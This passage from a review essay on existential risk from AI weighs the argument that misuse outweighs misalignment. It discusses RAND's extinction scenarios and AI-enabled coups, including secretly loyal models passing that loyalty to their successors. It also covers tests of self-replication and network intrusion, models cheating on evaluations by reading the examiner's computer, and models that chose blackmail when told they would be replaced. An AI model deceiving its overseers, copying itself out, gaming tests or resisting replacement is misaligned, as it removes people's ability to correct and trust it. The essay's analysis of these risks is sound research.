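Finally, Huemer doubts that a hostile AI could win. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, reportedly had an IQ of 167, but being cleverer than his guards didn't get him out of prison. Carlsen would beat AlphaZero if the program started without a knight, however much computing power it had. Huemer expects people to give themselves similar advantages over AI. This is a good argument for as long as people keep those advantages, but operators can give them away by loosening an AI system's permissions. Huemer himself worries that people will deliberately disable the safety features of a superintelligent AI. In that case, a person would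 have removed the safeguards, but the AI itself would still be dangerous.

### The people who control the technology

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* in response to the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. They argue that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology and use it to accumulate power and wealth. In their view, the industry leaders who signed the statement were in the best position to do this, and the regulations those leaders proposed against future rogue AI would strengthen that position.

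Their most useful argument for step 5 is that any harm a rogue AI could do is far more likely to come much earlier from a "rogue human" with AI's help. This is plausible because a person can supply whatever the AI still lacks, so the two together should become dangerous before the AI is dangerous by itself.

That makes misuse *possible* earlier, but it becomes likely only if somebody also wants the result. There is also an exception to the timing, because developers run a new model before they release it. A model that misbehaves unprompted could therefore do damage before any outsider can misuse it. OpenAI's agents, for example, were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face.

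Lazar and colleagues also argued that if the signatories believed existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres immediately. They inferred that most signatories expected runaway AI to need a significant scientific advance that nobody could foresee, which is roughly the sceptics' step 3. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it doesn't describe Christiano, who takes seriously the possibility of a superintelligence within a year. A company may also believe in the danger but keep its data centres running because it expects its rivals to carry on regardless.

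Huemer fears fanatics who might want everybody dead, while Lazar and colleagues fear people who want others to sell to or to rule. Such people need others alive, so Lazar and colleagues' argument supports step 5 better for permanent disempowerment than for extinction. They also count negligent and reckless people as rogue humans, but these people are not misusing AI in the sense of step 5.

### The argument from human frailty

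Carelessness is central to a broader argument that Swoboda and colleagues assembled from the remarks of several sceptics. They call it the argument from human frailty. Frailty here covers ignorance, bias, recklessness and selfishness, in organisations as well as individuals. In outline:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
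3. Therefore people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway.
5. If people can reduce the risk in this way and have good reasons to do so anyway, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios such as an AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend those resources.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the premise that every existential risk from AI requires human frailty. For example, researchers who have never met might each publish findings that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. A defender of the premise can answer that failing to check the combination was itself a frailty. But answering every example this way treats all technological disasters as human frailty, which makes the premise trivial. Hiltzik's remark that everything AI does comes down to human activity has the same problem.

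Identifying a necessary condition for a disaster also may not help prevent it. Fires need oxygen, for example, but a city can't prevent them by removing the air. Swoboda and colleagues suspect that some of the relevant frailties are incurable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most eminent AI researchers, disagree so sharply about the danger that leading experts on at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. This suggests that humanity may be poor at identifying and managing the danger.

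They object mainly to the fifth premise. To know which frailties matter, somebody has to study how the catastrophe would happen, much as an airline that wants to prevent pilot error has to know how planes crash. Even if reducing frailty is worthwhile, other work isn't necessarily a waste. They conclude that many serious AI risks would shrink if people dealt with familiar human limitations, but that sceptics haven't shown that research on takeover is unnecessary. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not establish step 5, because most of the frailties on the list involve no wish to harm anyone.

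### The distraction argument

Many critics complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial. A week later, according to *Big bang, low bar*, the *Washington Post* called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". A risk of human extinction can hardly be anything but hypothetical, since no one would survive to write about it.

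Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument with two premises. One is that talk about existential risk has four particular effects, and the other is that, if so, it distracts people from addressing present harms. They check each effect separately.

| Claimed effect of talk about existential risk | Assessment |
|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment. | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. |
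| Technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation. | They are prominent, but they already had power and money. Executives in tobacco and energy typically played risks down. |
| AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks. | There is limited evidence of this. Google's chief executive told employees that biased images from its Gemini model were "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. |
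| Politicians concentrate on future AI. | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. |

They also doubt the other premise, because attention is not always fixed, and interest in a large risk can spread to smaller ones. They allow that there may be some competition. For example, a regulator worried about bias might put cleaning up training data first, while one worried about extinction might think that useless. They find the distraction argument largely unsupported.

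Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a cause of immediate harm or as beneficial. They were much more concerned about the immediate risks than the existential ones, and reading about catastrophe did not distract them from the immediate risks. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislatures, because legislatures have limited time to pass laws, while a survey respondent can be concerned about many risks at once.

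The distraction argument is about what people should discuss, so it could be right without showing that misuse is the greater existential risk. Asteroids, for example, would be just as dangerous if newspapers covered them far too much. Some of the present harms that the argument's supporters care about, such as biased algorithms, also aren't misuse.

### Arsonists and faulty wiring

The simplest reply to all these arguments is that showing misuse is dangerous doesn't show misalignment is safe. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* compares AI to fire, which people can use to burn down a village but which can also spread after someone lights it with good intentions.

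Sceptics can fairly answer that they only called misalignment the smaller danger. Huemer, for example, thinks the chance of an evil superintelligence is small but not zero. But comparing the two dangers requires an estimate of both, and they are not independent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that someone who wants to set up a dictatorship with AI's help needs AI that reliably obeys over many steps. A person who expects powerful AI and considers tyrants the main danger is therefore assuming that developers will have largely solved the problem of making it obedient. This creates a tradeoff, because the same obedience makes AI more useful to the tyrant. The assumption matters less for a single terrible act, for which partial obedience might be enough.

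### Does misuse require the means that AI is supposed to lack?

Step 5 may also conflict with step 2, the claim that today's AI has no means of taking control. If AI can give a person the means to end humanity's prospects, then those means exist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that anyone who thinks misaligned AI could disempower humanity should accept that a group controlling an obedient AI could too. Their argument concerns future AI that surpasses people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. It also seems to work in reverse, since an AI that could subdue humanity for a dictator could presumably do so without one.

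The best answer is that a person who misuses AI, such as the dictator, may supply the intent, the money and a physical presence in the world. A nuclear bomb can't seize power, but it gives its owner the means to destroy a city. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, current language models may not put biological weapons within many people's reach, because making one takes laboratory know-how and equipment that most would-be attackers can't obtain. A terrorist who already had a laboratory might still become more dangerous with AI's advice. In that case misuse would be a serious threat even though the AI could do nothing by itself, and step 2 would be true.

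This answer is weaker if the person would be easy to replace. Carlsmith's list of routes to power includes ways for an AI system to get money and hire people. A misaligned system would also have its own aims, so it wouldn't need anyone else's intent. If AI did more and more of the work, the person would eventually only have to type an instruction, and it would be hard to argue that a system able to carry out that instruction lacked the means to do the same thing on its own.

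The type of catastrophe also matters. Someone who released an engineered disease with AI's help would not have shown that AI can take control of anything. But if an AI system could release the disease by itself, it could cause extinction without taking control, which would undermine step 1 instead. Permanent rule, by contrast, conflicts directly with step 2. Suppose a ruler seized power in an AI-enabled coup and kept it because automated forces obeyed him. Sceptics would have to explain why those forces could control a country on his orders but not without them. They might say that officials and engineers cooperate only because a human is in charge. That explanation is reasonable while the regime still needs their cooperation.

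Sceptics can therefore easily defend step 2 if the worst misuse they expect is a disaster that takes a lot of human work. Step 2 becomes harder to defend if they assume AI is more capable so that misuse could pose an existential risk.

### When one failure is final

Suppose that sceptics are nevertheless right that misuse is the larger risk. Say, with invented figures, that misuse has a 4% chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects and misalignment has a 1% chance. Eliminating misuse would still leave the 1% chance from misalignment, and after an existential catastrophe humanity could not try again with better priorities. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about superintelligence, which humanity would probably have only one chance to get right.

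The size of a risk is a poor guide to where the next million dollars should go. If that money could either halve a 1% risk from misalignment or cut a 4% risk from misuse by a tenth, spending it on misalignment would remove more risk (0.5 percentage points rather than 0.4), even though misalignment is the smaller risk.

Huemer agrees that people should try to avoid building an evil superintelligence even if the odds are small, and is glad that safety researchers are working on it. But he thinks advanced AI is more likely to save humanity from extinction than to cause it, since it might help defend against asteroids or find a cure in a pandemic. Lazar and colleagues object that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. But a distant danger can be urgent if the remedy takes decades to develop.

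Finality alone doesn't justify spending money, or it would justify preparing for every catastrophe anyone can imagine. A catastrophe must also be likely enough to be worth the cost of preparing for it, so the arguments about means and motive still matter. This reply doesn't refute step 5, but it makes the ranking of the two risks much less important for deciding what to do.

### What it means to say that people are to blame

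The claim that people are the real danger may mean that people cause the harm, that they intend it, or that they deserve blame for it. Harm counts as misuse only if someone intends it. Uber's self-driving software detected Elaine Herzberg six seconds before the car hit and killed her, but failed to recognise her as a person until it was too late, and the backup driver wasn't watching the road. People helped cause her death, and some of them arguably deserve blame, but nobody intended it.

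Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how ordinary people in Britain and the United States make these judgements. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money and it chooses to hack into bank accounts. Fifty participants rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100, and on average gave the AI 80 and the user 42. When the user instead told the AI to hack the accounts, a different group gave the user 82 and the AI 62.

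They then added the developer to the story. In the version where the user asked only for money, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the problem. In the version with a malicious user, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave the developer a large causal role in both versions, although it had not intended the theft. Including the developer reduced the user's ratings but barely affected the AI's. Participants evidently saw no contradiction in holding both the AI and its developer highly responsible.

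Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the banks. Participants gave that person 92, compared with about 80 for an AI that had made the same decision. These intuitions about short stories could be mistaken, but the claim that the real danger is people may appeal to us partly because we hold people more responsible than machines for the same act.

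Lawyers also separate fault from intention. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI developers, as professionals, owe their customers a duty of care and could be liable for breaching it. Some scholars treat conduct as negligent when

$$P \times L > B$$

where $P$ is the probability of a foreseeable harm, $L$ is the size of the loss and $B$ is the expected benefit, though others dispute this test. For extinction, $L$ is so large that even a small $P$ could make a developer negligent. The difficulty is foreseeability, since an autonomous system may do harm in ways that are hard to predict. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against letting developers claim that they can predict AI's benefits accurately but can't possibly predict its harms. Developers might also argue that somebody else's interference broke the chain of causation. The paper would allow this defence only against sophisticated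 attempts to defeat a system's safeguards, and not to companies whose safeguards were weak to begin with.

Philosophers have asked whether there might sometimes be nobody to blame for what a machine does. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) traces the idea of a "responsibility gap" to Matthias (2004), who described machines that nobody controls enough to take responsibility for their actions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) contrasts such cases with an ordinary car accident, in which the manufacturer may be at fault for installing the brakes badly. An autonomous AI system may have no human operator, and responsibility may be so diffuse that it has little effect on anyone's behaviour.

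Misuse and misalignment are closer than they look when developers know in advance that they may be unable to control what they are building. They can still decide whether to release the system, even though they can't predict what it will do. If it then disempowered humanity, they might deserve a great deal of blame, though the cause would still be misalignment. But holding developers responsible can help only if it changes what they do beforehand. A court can order a company to compensate the victims of a fraud, but after an extinction there would be no court and no victims left to compensate.

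## Scenario studies of extinction and seizure of power

Researchers can study a catastrophe that has never happened by working backwards from it. They assume an outcome, such as the death of every human, and ask what would have to be true for someone to bring it about with known technology. They can rule out a route if any of its requirements is impossible. A route whose requirements all look achievable becomes a scenario, and people can then argue about how hard each part would be.

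Sienicki and Sienicki list the stages that a scenario involving a disaster has to cover: AI causes harm in the real world, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. How the disaster starts is only a small part of what such a scenario has to explain.

Few people have tried to describe all the stages. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* models a sudden loss of control in three boxes: a superintelligent AI exists, it creates bioweapons and drones, and humanity goes extinct. The paper explains that people who worry about this outcome mostly try to prevent superintelligence or align it, so they spend less time on concrete scenarios. That focus is reasonable, but it does not answer the sceptics' question about means.

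### RAND's three routes to extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to answer that question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started out as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and they asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

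According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND team first considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war: a government could give AI a part in launch decisions, false information could convince leaders that they had to strike, or an AI could gain control of the weapons without permission. But even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the team expected some people to survive, because the explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". This does not rule out an irreversible collapse, which the team did not count as extinction.

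They were less confident about engineered diseases. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce eight billion people to 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one in two million. Recovery would be somewhat harder than the figure of 800,000 suggests, though, because survivors spread evenly would number only about a hundred in a city of a million and would have to find one another. The team thought that near-total lethality was probably achievable, but that an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. They could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

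The remaining route was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and releasing enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The authors called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental.

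That qualification matters for the sceptics' conclusion that existential risk from AI comes mainly from misuse. If a government could heat the planet this way without AI, the existential danger comes from people, and AI adds little to it. The scenario counts as misuse of AI only if AI makes some step possible or much easier, such as hiding the factories from inspectors.

Assessing the routes separately may also understate the danger. The authors point out that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and that a much smaller human population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

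### What an AI would need

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. the aim of causing it
2. access to the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to keep operating without human maintainers
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice the plan

Vermeer says that an AI lacking any of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

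Extinction would be much harder for an AI to cause than mass killing because the AI would have to keep running after almost everyone who could repair it had died, though not forever if extinction were its only aim. As people died, the power stations and data centres that today's AI depends on would almost certainly shut down, probably before the AI had reached the last survivors.

Access depends partly on what people choose to build. RAND has warned policymakers that a single software update could someday make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. In another RAND scenario, AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. Such control would largely meet the access requirement, but the robots might not be able to repair a power station.

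Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports a similar list from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Both lists include access and deception, but only RAND's includes the aim of extinction, because an AI could take control without intending to kill anyone.

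The RAND team also says that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* says that an AI could cause a catastrophe without intending to, as long as it is competent enough to carry out plans that lead to one. The two positions are compatible if they start from different situations. The RAND team reasoned that nobody could unintentionally heat the planet enough to cause extinction, because the work would have to be hidden from human observers. That is convincing while people can still shut the factories down. If AI systems already ran the factories and people could not intervene, the systems would not need to hide anything, and they could ruin the atmosphere while pursuing some other goal. RAND's claim that the AI must aim at extinction therefore holds while people are in charge, but may not hold after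 they lose control.

### Taking control before killing anyone

The Existential Risk Observatory makes a related criticism in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, arguing that conquerors seldom win by killing everybody. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory calculates that loss of control therefore required killing about 0.01% of the population. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

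The general point is right, but 0.01% is far too low as a measure of what conquest takes. The German army was already fighting its way across the Netherlands when the bombs fell. The Dutch surrendered to an enemy that could obviously bomb other cities too, so an AI would need comparable forces, or people would have to believe it had them. The occupation ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany. That should worry us more than it reassures us, because if all of humanity surrendered, there would be no allies left to liberate it.

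The Observatory also objects that RAND never explains why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and argues that an AI could manipulate people through the media or hire them with stolen money. One reader replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question. That is a fair defence, and the study's findings about direct killing could all be correct. But they are little help in assessing the risk from an AI that takes control first, the scenario most people who fear AI takeover have in mind.

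### Seizing power without an army of supporters

People who want power usually want others alive to rule over. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, starts from an outcome in which one person or a small group has seized control of a country.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, they point out that even dictators depend on people who can refuse to obey, and that AI could replace those people.

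Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, as well as robots that can fully replace soldiers. They say this is far beyond the AI of April 2025, when they published. They also estimate how many AI workers one company could run. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough computing power for about $10^{23}$ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$. If AI became as efficient as a brain, the number of human-equivalent copies would be between

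$$\frac{10^{23}}{10^{17}} = 10^{6} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{10^{23}}{10^{13}} = 10^{10}$$

or between one million and ten billion. The top of the range is ten thousand times the bottom, so this is a very rough guide, but even a million tireless experts would be a large staff for one conspirator.

AI could help such a conspirator in three ways. First, AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader. For example, an army under pressure from a rival might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone specifying which takes priority. If the head of state then gave an illegal order, some of the robots might follow it.

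Another is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could tell its research AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to its successors, until the army bought robots that would stage a coup on his orders. When Davidson and colleagues were writing, developers could already train AI to deceive people about its intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. They think deception would be harder to detect in better AI, though they accept that detection methods will improve too.

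Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could use it to hack into military robots or to design and build weapons without human workers who might reveal the plan.

The conspirators would not need to control the whole army. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such coups work if the rest of the army does not intervene. Established democracies rarely have them, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A robot army would have this protection only if someone designed it that way.

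This explains the means of takeover in more detail than most such arguments do, but it is doubtful that a small group would have exclusive access to the best AI. Davidson and colleagues agree that such a group would struggle to seize a country if everyone had equally good AI. They expect the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, but they report contrary evidence. In one dataset of the most expensive models, four groups built the models from 2000 to 2020, and more than twenty built the later ones.

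Their main answer is that progress may suddenly speed up once AI does the research. Davidson gives a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates in the first four months. A company four months ahead of its rivals might then have an enormous advantage. If progress stayed gradual, its rivals would probably catch up before it could do much with the lead.

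*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that hacking skills like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model will spread to competing companies and eventually to freely available models, and that a much smaller group will then be able to cause targeted political disruption. That is plausible, but disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it. A group that cut off the capital's electricity would still need people to occupy the ministries. If the skills spread widely, more attackers will also have them, but any one group will be less likely to have exclusive access.

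### When a coup becomes existential

A coup in one country would be a disaster for its citizens, but most of humanity would still control its own future. The coup would be an existential catastrophe only if it permanently disempowered humanity, which would require the new rulers to dominate the rest of the world and keep power indefinitely.

Davidson and colleagues think both are possible. A country with superintelligent AI might stop others from building their own, develop weapons that changed the balance of power as much as nuclear weapons did, or grow much faster than everyone else. In *AI-enabled coups*, a post announcing the study of the same name, they suggest that the best strategy for taking over the world might be to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country leads in AI. The rulers could then make their power permanent with AI systems that kept pursuing their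 goals far into the future.

Davidson and colleagues support these later steps much more briefly than the coup itself. Old age, quarrels over succession and foreign enemies have limited every previous dictatorship. AI could plausibly remove the first two limits, since it doesn't age and copies of a loyal system needn't compete for power. But they accept that if the rulers controlled only one state, other countries could stop them from making their power permanent, although those countries might instead sign a lasting treaty not to interfere. The existential version of the scenario therefore depends on a very large lead over other countries as well as a successful coup.

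Misuse could also become existential through war. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* includes a scenario in which people use an aligned AI to fight a war that causes extinction. If RAND is right about nuclear weapons, such a war would require more than today's arsenals.

The human leader of a coup might also lose control afterwards. Davidson and colleagues argue that the danger of a coup exists whether or not developers learn to align AI. If developers succeed, a conspirator can have obedient systems. If they fail without noticing, he may unknowingly rely on systems with their own aims, which help him into power and later take it from him. Commenters on the post discussed what to call a coup whose human leader believes he is in charge while the AI systems are almost certain to win in the end. Such a coup would be a mixed case, with no single right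 answer to whether a human or an AI took over.

### An illustration with four conditions

RAND's list can show how much misuse and autonomous action have in common. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that each of the four requirements has a 50% chance of being met, given that the ones before it are met. The chance that an AI acting on its own meets all four is

$$0.5^4 = 0.0625$$

or about 6%. Now suppose a person who wants humanity to die out gives the AI that aim. The other three requirements remain, and the chance becomes

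$$0.5^3 = 0.125$$

or 12.5%. Supplying the aim doubles the chance, but it doesn't give the AI access to weapons or chemical plants, keep it running after its maintainers die, or enable it to deceive anyone. Misuse and autonomous action share most of their requirements.

The 12.5% applies only if a person with this aim exists and has the AI, so it doesn't show that misuse is twice as likely to cause extinction. If the chance of that were 50%, the overall figure for misuse would be about 6% again, and at 10% it would be just over 1%.

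Because the two risks share requirements, they tend to rise and fall together. If better security cut the chance of access from 50% to 10%, the 6.25% would fall to 1.25% and the 12.5% to 2.5%. Other measures would reduce only one risk, such as teaching AI systems never to adopt the aim by themselves (autonomous risk) or keeping murderous people away from AI (misuse).

People can supply more than an aim. If a head of state who lawfully commanded the weapons supplied both the aim and the access, two requirements would remain and the figure would be 25%. But someone or something would still have to find the last survivors after society had collapsed.

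Seizing power has different requirements from causing extinction. Conspirators don't need to outlive everyone who maintains their machines, because they can make the engineers keep working. They do need enough force to stop anyone from removing them from power. These requirements overlap with those for an AI acting autonomously as much as the requirements for extinction do. Davidson and colleagues write that their scenarios mostly carry over "like-for-like" to AI takeover.

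The percentages also depend on how finely someone divides the problem. If they split each of the four requirements into two and give each half a 50% chance, the combined probability falls from about 6% to 0.4%, even though nothing in the world has changed.

### What scenarios cannot establish

A scenario can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people would try to seize power. They illustrate their argument with a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a government AI project in 2030, makes the army's machines secretly loyal to himself, and orders robots to surround the White House. Details like these make a story easier to believe, but each one makes that exact story less likely. Someone who finds the Reeves story far-fetched hasn't shown that AI-enabled coups in general are unlikely.

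Scenario studies can also miss routes that nobody has imagined. RAND's hypothesis was that no convincing extinction scenario exists. One convincing scenario would refute it, but examining three methods could never prove it. Davidson and colleagues say that their list of paths is incomplete. They left out, for example, a company that grows until it legally owns most of the economy, and an AI so persuasive that people vote its owner into power. A study that starts from what an attacker needs will also miss gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over their influence bit by bit, because it involves no attacker.

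A study that misses routes to extinction or a seizure of power understates the danger, but it can also overstate the danger by missing obstacles. People who write scenarios about defeating humanity usually spend less time on humanity's responses than on the attack. In the Reeves story, military leaders "watch helplessly" as he declares himself head of state, but real officers might have kept some older equipment that his systems couldn't control.

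History provides more evidence about coups than about extinction. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that human extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened, so studying it involves deep uncertainty. By contrast, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so we know that some people want to seize power. But the people who took power in those coups all needed human supporters, so their time in power is poor evidence of how long a ruler with an automated army would last.

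## Laboratory tests of what AI systems can do and choose to do

Researchers can test some of the abilities that takeover scenarios assume, though they cannot test a takeover itself. They can also observe what AI systems do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. The capability tests bear on step 2 of the sceptics' argument, that today's AI has no means of taking control, and the behaviour tests bear on the missing premise about motive.

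### Copying itself to other computers

An AI system that could copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control would be much harder to switch off. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, published RepliBench, a set of tests of this ability. RepliBench divides self-replication into four tasks: getting money and computing power, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's systems, installing the copy somewhere else, and keeping it running there.

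Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, did best of the five models that AISI tried. On 15 of the 20 families of tasks, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is a generous standard. If $p$ is the chance of success on a single attempt, an even chance over ten attempts requires only

$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.5, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.067$$

or about 7%. A system trying to escape from a company might not get ten attempts, because a failed one could alert somebody. The models could rent computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

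Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests then rose from about 5% for the models of 2023 to 60% for the best models of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. AISI still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed, and it had not seen a model try to copy itself unprompted. A 60% success rate on separate tasks also doesn't mean a 60% chance of completing them all. If each of the four jobs had an independent 60% chance of success, the chance of completing all four would be about 13%.

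Those scores are from 2025 models, and the models of late 2026 are far better at one of the skills needed to escape.

### Breaking into a company's network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI agents can practise attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. According to AISI, the model completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

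AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

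A model that succeeded in all twelve attempts might still fail about one time in five, since a true success rate of 78% would produce that result 5% of the time. That failure rate would do little to protect a company under attack, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 and an attacker could afford to try again.

Three conditions made success easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also stresses. Nobody was defending the network during the attack. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

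The missing safeguards matter a lot for predicting what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. They matter less for predicting what a model's developer, who may run it without safeguards, or a thief who has stolen the weights could do. The lack of safeguards also doesn't explain the improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol had its safeguards off too and made no progress.

The missing defenders are a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about AI taking control. In an earlier comparison of models, AISI said that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and did not penalise an attacker for setting off alerts. In a real company, someone might notice a strange login and disconnect the machine. Zero Energy measured whether a model could get in, but not whether it could stay in once people tried to remove it.

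The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with challenges on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", which gives some idea of the upper limit of their abilities.

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this rating, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy result supports it.

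Carlsmith lists hacking among the ways an AI system might gain power, and hacking could provide some of the access to physical systems that RAND thought an AI would need to cause extinction. So one part of the means of taking control exists. But a tester told the models to attack, so Zero Energy is at least as good evidence about misuse as about AI taking control. A criminal with the same model and no safeguards would not need it to have aims of its own.

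### Scores that flatter the model

Capability scores can be too high because models cheat on the tests. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. They passed the others by cheating, for example by finding a published solution on the internet or reading the answer from the computers running the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

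Test scores can also understate what a model can do. AISI has found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a test that tightly limits computing power may miss abilities that a user with more of it would discover.

Cheating makes a capability score less reliable, because a model that takes the answer from the examiner's computer may be bad at the exercise. But it is also useful evidence about behaviour, because the model accessed that computer without being asked to.

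### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known behaviour test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email and gave them harmless business goals. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. It could accept being replaced, object, or threaten to reveal the affair.

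Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In other versions of the experiment, some models leaked company secrets or, in a deliberately extreme case, let an executive die. The bad behaviour almost disappeared when Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, so something about that pressure was causing it.

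*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Anthropic said that systems from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to behave harmfully. Anthropic also said that it knew of no such case in actual use at the time.

Developers can train this behaviour away, at least in the test. In May 2026 Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training them directly on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour on it but did not improve their results on separate audits. A low rate of misbehaviour on a well-known test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere once developers have had time to train for it.

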